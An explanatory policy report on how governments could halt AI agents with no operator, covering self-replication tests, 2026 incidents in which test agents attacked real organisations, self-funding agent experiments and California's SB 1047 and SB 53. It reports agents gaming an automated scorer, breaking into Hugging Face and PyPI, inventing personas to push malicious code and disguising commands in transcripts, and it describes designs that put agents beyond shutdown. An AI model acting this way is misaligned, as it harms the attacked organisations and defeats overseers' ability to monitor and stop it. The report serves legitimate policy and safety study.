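# Government authority to halt AI systems that no operator controls

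## What it means for an AI system to have no operator

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, renting servers or making payments. It normally has an operator, the person or company that runs it and can change its instructions or switch it off. A government that wants an AI system stopped usually orders someone in that position to stop it. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), gives an example from June 2026, when the US government told the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The order worked because Anthropic existed, fell under US law and controlled access to the models.

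The ordinary method fails if any of those is missing. An agent can outlast the company that launched it, or work for someone nobody can identify. A judge cannot make up for the missing operator by ordering the agent itself to stop, because current law, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), treats AI as property with no rights or duties.

An *ownerless agent* is one that no living person or existing company operates or claims to own. A *self-sustaining agent* obtains and pays for its own computing without a person's continuing help. An agent can have one property without the other. An ownerless agent on a prepaid server stops running when the credit runs out, and a self-sustaining agent may have an owner who checks on it regularly. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't make an agent ownerless or self-sustaining. It lets the agent pay without anyone's approval, but whoever runs its servers or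 its model can still shut them down (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The hard problem is an agent that is both ownerless and self-sustaining. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that someone could assemble a fully independent agent from existing technology, though they concede that no complete example exists yet.

An AI system can have an operator even when it is unclear who is to blame for what the system does. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises but does not settle the question of whether the owner, the user who triggered an act or the organisation that deployed the agent should answer for what it does. The answer matters a great deal for compensation but less for stopping the agent, since a government can send the same order to all three.

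### Four ways to lose the operator

Sometimes the operator is present and willing to stop the agent but has suffered a *loss of control*, meaning that the system acts outside the direction of those responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. The agent may have copied itself to machines on which the operator has no account, or changed the passwords. Telling it to stop may not help because, as Perez observes, an instruction is only one more consideration that affects what the model does. A cooperative operator is still very useful, because it knows which model the agent uses and which accounts the agent started with, and it can hand over the logs.

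A *hidden or unreachable operator* could stop the agent, but nobody can make them do it. They may be anonymous, or known but living in a country that won't cooperate. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that operators would choose to disappear largely to avoid tax. If the authorities cannot trace an automated tax-filing service to an owner, its income may go untaxed, and it can then charge less than a rival that pays tax. Qu and colleagues add that some people release agents as experiments, out of ideology or to do harm, and that the threat of liability may not deter them.

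A deployer can also give up control on purpose. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design that starts from existing technology, describes one way to do this. The deployer runs the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, and the agent generates its own cryptographic keys inside. From then on the deployer cannot extract the keys, inspect the agent or sign anything in its place. A court might punish the deployer, but that would not recover the keys. Hu and Fangting also claim that nobody else involved can stop such an agent, including the companies that supply its model and hardware. That claim is too strong for an agent on a single machine, because the machine's owner can cut the power without being able to read the memory. It could hold only if other machines take over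 when one is shut down.

An AI system may have no operator at all because its owner has died, the company that ran it has dissolved, or the members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that manages shared funds through votes on a blockchain, have lost interest and stopped voting. Fagan gives the example of an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them out, takes payments and pays its bills. If the record of ownership disappears, the newsletter keeps arriving. Some agents may never have had an operator. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers agents set up from the start to act on their own behalf, as well as agents still running after the person they worked for has died. Fagan also discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's view that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without human instruction.

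Fagan would prefer that the law assign an owner. For an untraceable agent on a cloud company's servers, he proposes giving ownership to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody. Authorities would then have someone to direct orders to, but only after that party had broken in, which is most of the work of halting the agent.

An AI system with a hidden operator looks the same from outside as one with no operator. Hu and Fangting note that nothing on a blockchain distinguishes a wallet whose owner has died from one whose owner is asleep. A government that has to act within hours will often not know which kind of system it faces, and an operator who wants to escape liability has good reason to make the system look as if no one operates it.

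### What a running agent depends on

Every agent of this kind combines a model with a program. The model only produces output. If somebody asks it to send an email, it outputs a request, and the program, which has access to the email account, sends the email. Perez draws this distinction because the program is conventional software, and revoking its credentials, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop it whatever the model produces. The model is a file of learned numbers, the *model weights*, which anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run.

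Perez maps six places where somebody can halt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply, and finds that none of them stops it completely. Qu and colleagues examine the same question through an agent's running costs.

| What the agent needs | Who can usually cut it | What the cut does | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Whoever stores the file or runs the model | Ends new output from that copy | Other copies; instructions the model has already issued |
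| Processors | The compute provider (a company that rents out processing power) or the machine's owner | Halts whatever runs on those machines | Files elsewhere, from which the agent can restart |
| Electricity | The data centre or the utility | Halts all equipment on that supply, other customers' included | Copies elsewhere; the cut may corrupt the logs |
| Network access | The host or the internet provider | Isolates the agent from tools, payments and other copies | Local computing, which can reconnect later |
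| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | The service that accepts them | Locks the agent out of that service | Access to other services; the program may find a substitute |
| Money | Customers and payment services; sometimes whoever issued the currency | Leaves the rent unpaid, so that hosts close accounts | The agent's files, and any reserves it still has |

Whether a company can cut off an AI agent's access to its model depends on who has the model's weights. Many agents send their requests to a model on a company's servers. The company can refuse to answer, and the agent then has to find another model. If the weights are on the agent's own machines, it doesn't need a company to answer its requests.

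Cutting off an AI agent's money is a slow way to stop it. Qu and colleagues treat an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating cost, or E[R] ≥ C_op. That cost includes model use, outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. A government can reduce the agent's revenue by driving customers away or raise its costs by making services more expensive, but an agent with savings may carry on for months at a loss. Bankruptcy isn't final either. Hu and Fangting describe an agent on a blockchain with an empty wallet as frozen, and anybody who adds money to the wallet, even decades later, revives it.

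AI law barely reaches the lower layers. Perez surveyed forty instruments written to govern AI and found none in force that covers the servers on which a deployment runs, the processors or the power supply. None provides for a halt at several sites at once. His survey leaves out general powers over emergencies, telecommunications and property, so governments may still have power there, but they would be using laws not written with agents in mind. Cutting an agent off at any layer would not take back messages it has already sent or payments it has already made.

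### One copy or many

Qu and colleagues grade agents by how much they can do without a human sponsor. At the second of their four levels, an agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host, so shutting down that one instance disables it however much money it has. At the third level, the agent can rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them and resume work there. Stopping it then means stopping all of its copies, because it can survive the loss of any one machine.

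In one model, an agent and its copies persist as a family when new copies appear faster than anyone removes them, or λ_spawn > λ_takedown. If an agent starts twelve copies a day and the authorities remove ten, the family grows by two a day, so enforcement slows its growth but doesn't end it. But the inequality compares average rates. Authorities who can't keep up with the copying could still end the agent by coordinating to remove every copy within the same hour, provided that no stored file remained from which it could restart.

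Copies may also share a weakness, so a government learns very little from the number of copies until it knows what they have in common. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, all the copies draw on a single wallet that the developer set up, and the developer can hinder all of them by withdrawing the funds. This would not work if each copy had its own wallet. Similarly, if a hundred copies all query a model on one company's servers, that company can stop all of them.

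### What a legal order needs

An order needs an *addressee*, the person or body it commands to act. It also needs a legal basis, a statute or doctrine that allows the court or official to give that order on the facts of the case. The court or official must have jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the addressee or the property in question. Someone must also be able to carry out the order.

Lawyers can easily overlook the last of these. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and asked what was missing when someone could have stopped the system but nobody did. For agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop them, and much less often the authority. This result is suggestive at best, because whether somebody could have stopped a system is a counterfactual judgement, and language models made it. But it fits the cases above.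 In two of them, the government can find the right person, but that person cannot comply.

Several legal terms recur in this report. A proceeding *in personam* is brought against a person, and the judgment binds that person. A proceeding *in rem* is brought against a thing and decides what happens to it, whether or not an owner appears. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys it can be punished for contempt. A judge makes an *ex parte order* after hearing only the side that asked for it, usually because there is no time to hear the other side or because a warning would defeat the purpose. An *emergency power* lets officials act or give orders at once in a crisis, under authority the law granted in advance.

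US safety law requires some regulators to go to court to halt a dangerous activity and lets others order the halt themselves in an emergency. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, effective for up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable. Both kinds of order are normally directed at a company that knows how to shut down its plant. An ownerless AI agent has no operator to name as defendant in proceedings against a person (*in personam*), so a government must either order someone else, such as a compute provider, to act or proceed against the agent itself.

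Some writers would fix this by making the agent a legal person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests this could help manage risk where responsibility has become too diffuse. Qu and colleagues consider a limited version, under which a claimant could sue an agent or obtain an injunction against it, because such remedies may need a stable target. They also worry that full personhood would let the people behind the agent avoid responsibility. Even the limited version provides only a defendant. An agent that ignores its operator may also ignore a court order, and someone would still have to find its money or machines to enforce the order.

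### A hypothetical case

Suppose a small US software company, Pellwick, builds an agent that probes customers' networks for security weaknesses and charges for its reports. Pellwick then fails and dissolves. Nobody buys the software, and no former employee has a password or key that still works. The agent keeps running and begins to probe networks whose owners never hired it and to bill those owners. Its probing twice knocks a hospital's booking system offline.

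The agent runs in three places. One copy runs on a US cloud account that is still in Pellwick's name. Another runs on a server that the agent rents from a foreign host, which ignores requests from other countries' courts and police. The remaining copies run on machines that the agent rents through a decentralised market, where strangers offer spare computers and software matches them with customers. Each copy has the full weights and the program. When one stops responding, the others rent a replacement. All the copies pay from one cryptocurrency wallet, and each has the key.

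The US cloud company is easy to order to act because it has an office, falls under US jurisdiction and can close the account in minutes. The foreign host can also close the account but does not intend to obey. On the decentralised market, each owner can unplug one machine but probably does not know what runs on it, and the government does not know who the owners are. No bank or other company holds the wallet, and some of the agent's paying customers still think they are dealing with Pellwick.

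## How close AI systems have come to running without an operator

To run without an operator, an AI agent would have to obtain computers to run on, copy its model weights to them, avoid interruptions and pay its bills. AI models can already do parts of this in tests, and in 2026 agents broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the exercises the agents were working on. But nobody has documented an agent doing all of it for long without a person looking after it.

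### Tests of self-replication

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources such as money and computing, extracting model weights from company storage, and starting copies on new machines and keeping them running. AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors. The five models it tested could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves and copy weights that had only simple protection. They had trouble passing the checks providers use to verify a customer's identity and setting up copies that would last.

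AI models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). AISI had seen these gains only in controlled, simplified environments.

AISI designed RepliBench so that a model that can't do the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all would succeed. A real agent would have to complete every step in order while companies tried to keep it out. As a rough illustration, an agent with a 60% chance at each of four steps would get through all four about 13% of the time. It would do better if it could retry, and worse if a failed attempt led someone to close its account. The rise to 60% removes low scores as a reason to think that models can't replicate in the real world, but it doesn't prove that they can.

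In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had made the much stronger claim that two openly released models had already replicated themselves. Their set-up made this fairly easy, because each model had a program for running commands on a machine that already held its weights, and the researchers told it to make a copy. The models didn't have to find another machine, pay for it or get past anyone's security. The experiment showed that a model could copy files and start a program, which is far less than it would need to do to survive on the internet.

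### The incidents of 2026

Accidents provided better evidence about the real world. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents they were testing in hacking exercises had attacked real organisations. All three had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Their accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

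| Who ran the agents | Main activity against real organisations | When the operator noticed | How the operator stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8–13 July | 19 July | Stopped the tests by 20 July; shut down the last related model version on 29 July |
| Anthropic | From April | 23 July | Stopped all its hacking tests the same day |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | Ended every run within an hour of the alert |

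OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out on OpenAI's premises, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found one another through an internal service that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Many of them had a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access in several others.

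OpenAI did nothing to stop the attack because it didn't know about it. Activity fell sharply on 12 July. METR and Redwood Research attribute this partly to the agents' failure to find anything useful and partly to the end of many of their runs, including those of every coordinator the investigators identified. Test runs have limited budgets and end whether or not anyone is watching, but a self-sustaining agent would have no such limit.

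OpenAI had earlier chances to step in. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI's staff traced it to agents that were using the package service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the service crashed under the agents' traffic. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signals and failed to act on them.

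Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in on 20 July, when it found that they had collected the same credentials that Hugging Face knew the intruder had taken. These later dates are based largely on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident.

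Anthropic's agents went unnoticed for much longer. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found six in which one of its Claude models had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

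In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 stole credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it had identified the target as real. Anthropic finds this last case encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. The operator did not intervene during any of the three attacks.

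AISI was the quickest to react. It ran hacking exercises 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately enabled. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. After three days, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

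### Whether the operators could still stop their agents

All three operators could end the tests within about a day of noticing the problem because they or their partners controlled the computers the agents ran on. The agents chose targets and planned attacks with very little human help, but they still ran where their operators had put them. Anthropic reports that Claude never copied itself elsewhere, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its test machine.

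OpenAI came closest to losing that control. By 19 July its agents had administrator access to part of the cloud system it used for research. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six workloads that the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. An agent trying to avoid shutdown might have used the same access to lock staff out. These agents seem not to have had that aim. METR and Redwood Research found them preoccupied with the scorer, and Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's post-mortem, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported. That is reassuring about these agents, but it also means that nobody has seen what happens when an agent with this much access resists shutdown.

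OpenAI also took nine days from the start of containment to find and shut down the last version of the research model behind most of the attack, even though it was searching its own systems with help from outside experts. A government that ordered a company to shut down every copy of a model could hardly count on a faster result.

Ending a run doesn't remove what the agent has left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier break-in and used them to regain administrator access. One of AISI's agents left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. No agent had to keep running for this to happen, since files on a server were enough. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material. A stop order sent only to the operator would have left it in place.

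Operators also need records they can trust. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined, an agent had made one command look like another, always on a small scale. Where the agents' reasoning mentioned a motive for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But a person who relied on one of these transcripts to decide whether to stop a run would also be misled.

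So the operator could still halt its agents in every case, though it took OpenAI some work. This sample is biased, however, because most of what is known about these incidents comes from operators that kept logs and chose to publish. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, but it announced the attack before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own agents. Victims of an ownerless agent would be in that position permanently, with evidence of an attack but no operator to explain it or switch the agent off.

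### Agents that pay their own way

None of those agents had to pay for its own computing, and the evidence that an agent could do so for long is much weaker. Mythos 5's attack on PyPI is a small example of the difficulty. The agent needed money to get a phone number, which it needed to get an email address. It tried several ways to get the money and all of them failed, but it then found a free email provider that accepted it anyway. The episode suggests that a capable agent can often get around a payment or an identity check, but not that it can earn an income.

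Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent that matched both figures would have about $32 left for other expenses. But the figures come from different systems, and one good week is weak evidence of a steady income. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that uses real freelance projects, one of the leading agents of the time succeeded on only 2.5%. Models have improved a great deal since, so current ones could probably earn more than that score suggests. But Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and running costs together, and an agent that completes more jobs can still lose money on each one.

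Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to make agents fund themselves. A team at Phala Network, which offers computing inside sealed processors, launched it in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment in *Spore in the Wild*, using the original agent's social media posts, blockchain records and interviews with two of the developers. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it online and pays for its computing out of the proceeds. If the token's market value reaches $500,000 in time, the agent launches offspring with slightly altered settings. Otherwise, it shuts itself down.

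The original agent had thirteen descendants over four generations, but by 18 May 2025 it was the only one still running. The agents' income came from people speculating on tokens, so it depended on how long the agents could hold the speculators' attention. Automated traders wiped out a generation of agents by buying up new tokens the moment they went on sale.

The response to those traders is the best evidence of how independent the agents were. The project's rules allowed no direct human intervention in an agent's operation. Yet Hu and Rong describe a "hastily-written" patch to the launch process, which annoyed genuine buyers, followed by another redesign for the next generation. The developers probably did this work. The agents paid for their own computing, but people were apparently still repairing the system that let them reproduce.

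Claims from 2026 are larger and harder to check. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes an interview with Sigil Wen, whose company Extraordinary is building an agent called Conway. Wen, who has a product to promote, claims that thousands of agents already run by themselves. The agents supposedly use up $1,000 in server credits within minutes as they compete to make money. That spending doesn't show that they earn as much, or that nobody adds money to their accounts.

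Another project, build or die, gives agents a deposit and lets them run until it is gone. Its list of agents that have ended, *The Graveyard*, contains 66 agents, some of which a user stopped early. Their final recorded messages describe fairly ordinary failures. One agent added a subscription pop-up but never used the email list, and another ran out of money while looking for some emails in the wrong directory. The list omits agents that are still running, so it can't be used to calculate a survival rate. It does show that an agent that can't cover its costs normally stops when its money runs out, without any official having to act.

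Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI agent operates without human involvement. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of AI agents that invest in cryptocurrency, couldn't establish whether the software traded by itself or a person had to approve the trades, even for four projects with public blockchain addresses. The blockchain recorded each transaction but not who or what had started it.

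### How long an abandoned agent could last

An agent with savings can run without breaking even. The original Spore.fun agent had about $114,000 in its wallet in May 2025, enough to pay for 13 years of running at a dollar an hour. This is close to a best case, since the value of cryptocurrency can collapse and a more capable model may cost far more to run. Still, it suggests that an abandoned agent with large savings may appear sooner than one that earns enough to cover its costs and spreads to new machines.

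Such an agent might break down long before it ran out of money. Websites change, services close and hosts alter their terms, so the agent would have to keep repairing its own software. Qu and colleagues treat reliable self-repair as an unsolved problem, because an agent that modifies itself can damage abilities it already had. Small mistakes also build up over a long run because the agent relies on its own earlier output. Better models should reduce both problems, but a test lasting a few days is little evidence of whether an agent can cope for years. Spore.fun had been running for less than five months when Hu and Rong recorded its last surviving agent, and its developers were still available to answer the researchers' questions.

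## California's SB 1047 and the shutdown duty that did not become law

Governments can prepare for abandoned agents by requiring developers of powerful models to keep the ability to shut those models down. California nearly adopted such a requirement in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed both houses in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Legislators had to decide which copies of a model a developer could fairly be required to shut down, and they excluded the copies that an ownerless agent would be most likely to run on.

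### What developers would have had to do

SB 1047 applied to *covered models*, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. When the bill was before the Assembly in June 2024, the most advanced models had taken about a tenth as many operations to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

SB 1047 would have required developers, before they started training a covered model, to be able to carry out a *full shutdown* promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, and stopping the model and all its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies and copies combined with other software, so an AI agent built on a covered model would normally have counted as a derivative.

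The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models but let them choose the conditions for doing so. Each developer had to describe those conditions in a written safety protocol and follow it. A developer that set a high threshold for shutdown might never have had to act. A separate clause limited this freedom by barring developers from using or offering a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of *critical harm*. Critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

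A developer carrying out a shutdown would also have had to consider, "as appropriate", whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. If a power company used a model to balance its grid, for example, switching the model off without warning could cause the kind of damage the shutdown was meant to prevent. The bill didn't specify how much disruption was acceptable or require developers to warn anyone who relied on the model.

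The bill also did not define "promptly". OpenAI needed nine days to finish shutting down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and a court might well have found that too long for a company that was supposed to have prepared for a shutdown before it began training.

All of these duties depended on the developer still existing. The bill didn't require a developer that was closing down to pass its shutdown capability to anyone else.

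### Released and stolen copies

Until June 2024 the bill had a much wider definition of full shutdown. It covered every copy on computers held by the developer or by anyone who operated a large computing cluster, which would have included a stolen copy running in a big data centre. It excluded models obtained under a standard licence that the parties had not negotiated individually. Developers often use such licences for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

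The exception did not reassure open-source developers. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, argued that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. The Chamber said this would discourage them from releasing weights at all. It found the exception hard to interpret and too narrow. It wanted liability to fall on the user who intended the harm.

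In response, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer could then build the shutdown capability into the hardware it used to train or run the model, and downloaded copies would not contain a kill switch. The final bill applied the same limit to the covered model itself. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* concludes that a developer has no duty to shut down copies that other people use once it has released the weights.

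In August, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, described further concessions in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model (train it further on new data) would have no obligations as a developer. The original developer would be responsible only for harm that its model had caused or materially enabled.

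This largely answered the objection about shutdown, but it also left out most of the copies that matter for ownerless agents. Better drafting probably couldn't have kept them in, because a skilled user who had downloaded the weights could probably remove a built-in kill switch. A strict duty to shut down released copies would in practice have been a ban on releasing them. The final bill instead tried to deal with the danger before release, by barring developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm. If the developer's assessment turned out to be wrong, the bill offered no way to recall the copies.

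The shutdown duty probably didn't cover stolen copies either. The bill didn't define "controlled", but it would be odd to say that a developer controls a copy on a thief's server. The bill required developers to protect the weights against sophisticated attackers, and to report any theft or escape of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm to California's Attorney General within 72 hours. Legislators had therefore considered that a model might escape, but they didn't require anyone to stop it afterwards.

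In the hypothetical case, the developer's shutdown duty would not have covered any of the agent's three copies. Pellwick was not a developer under the bill because it built the agent on a model and did no training on the required scale. Whoever trained the model does not control any of the places where the agent now runs.

### The duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 would also have placed duties on anyone operating a large computing cluster, defined as a set of closely networked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that minimum size would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the bill's computing threshold for a covered model.

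The duties arose when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The operator then needed "know-your-customer" procedures to establish who the customer was and how it paid, including any cryptocurrency wallet. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model and record the internet addresses from which the customer connected. The operator had to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

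This last duty could have been more useful against an ownerless agent than anything the bill required of developers. The company that runs a data centre still exists after its customer dissolves, and it can cut off the machines without a password or the agent's help. The wording covered any model on the customer's machines, even one too small to be a covered model, and it applied to running a model as well as training one. Released and stolen copies, which fell outside the developer's duty, could therefore fall within this one.

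The duty's main weakness was that it applied only to very large customers. A single processor performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill didn't specify the period over which to measure a customer's computing, but no sensible reading would include an agent that rented a few machines. An agent would probably have triggered the duty only if it ran a very large number of copies through one account or tried to train a successor. It could have stayed below the threshold by spreading its copies over several providers.

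The phrase "under the customer's control" might also have been disputed. A lawyer could have argued that a dissolved company controls nothing, or that no one controls an agent that ignores its operator. The argument would probably have failed, because the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally. In any case, a company able to shut down a customer's machines can do so whether or not the customer still controls what runs on them.

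A more serious problem was that the final bill did not require cluster operators to use their shutdown capability. The March 2024 version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), required operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", but that phrase only described what the capability was for. The final text removed the reference to an emergency and added no other trigger. A cloud company that built the capability and then refused to use it would not have broken this part of the bill, and the government would have needed a different law to make it act.

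The bill set much lower penalties for cluster operators than for developers. An operator could face a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. A developer whose first violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train its model. For a covered model, that maximum was at least $10 million.

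Even if the shutdown duty had applied to the copy of Pellwick's agent on the US cloud account, it would have added little, because the cloud company can already close an ordinary account in minutes. The duty would have been more useful for a customer using thousands of machines, because a company that had never practised a shutdown might miss some of them. It would not have covered the strangers' computers on the decentralised market, because a single home computer is not a computing cluster.

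### What the amendments removed

The June amendments broadened the developer's duty in one respect. Before then, a developer did not need to be able to shut down its model if it could give reasonable assurance in advance that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers could not test a model before they had trained it. The committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have had to prepare for a shutdown.

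Later changes mostly weakened the bill. According to *California Dreamin'* (2024), a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, the July version let the Attorney General ask a court to order a developer to modify a model, shut it down fully or delete it. The August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion. Calvin said this brought the bill closer to existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury.

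Even after this change, the final bill allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so the Attorney General could still have asked for a shutdown. But a judge might have hesitated to order the deletion of a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars when the legislature had just removed that remedy from the text.

Both versions also required a defendant that had broken the law. If affiliated companies had deliberately structured themselves to avoid liability, and this would frustrate a penalty or an injunction, the court could disregard the structure and hold all of them liable. That provision would have helped against a developer hiding behind shell companies, but not if every company involved had dissolved.

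The August amendments also removed a plan that might have helped with ownerless agents. Under the June draft, a new state office called the Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response. A committee would have advised the Governor on when to declare an emergency. The amendments cut the division and gave three of its tasks to another agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The final bill contained nothing on emergencies. The Governor would have had the same emergency powers either way, but the guidance would have required officials to plan how to use them when there was no developer to contact.

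### The veto and its replacement

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) records. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes part of his explanation. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and supported safety protocols with enforceable consequences. But he thought the bill was not based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. He also objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

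None of these objections was to requiring a shutdown capability, which failed because Governor Newsom vetoed the whole bill. His point about smaller models has some force here, because an agent that pays for its own computing has good reason to choose a cheap model, which might well fall below the bill's threshold.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, based a narrower bill about transparency on their recommendations. In July the Assembly committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control after a serious incident, but stressed that they would not have to keep that ability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, no longer included the disclosure requirement when Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The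 Act imposes no shutdown duty on developers or cluster operators and gives no official the power to order a shutdown.

| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers be able to shut models down? | Yes, those they control | No |
| Must large computing clusters be able to shut down customers' models? | Yes, for customers using enough computing to train a covered model | No |
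| Who receives incident reports? | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline after discovery | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |
| When is stolen or escaped weights an incident? | When it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | When it results in death or bodily injury |
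| What could the Attorney General seek? | Penalties, damages, injunctions and other relief | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations to report *critical safety incidents*. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July version of the bill also counted loss of control that damaged property. Incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

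The Hugging Face attack shows how much these definitions leave out. No one was reported hurt, so the attack would not have counted as a reportable loss of control. It might have qualified as deception, but it is debatable whether trying to fool an automated scorer amounts to subverting a developer's controls.

The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it gets from developers. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office can choose whether to review those reports. It may pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and only against developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the Act if they fail to.

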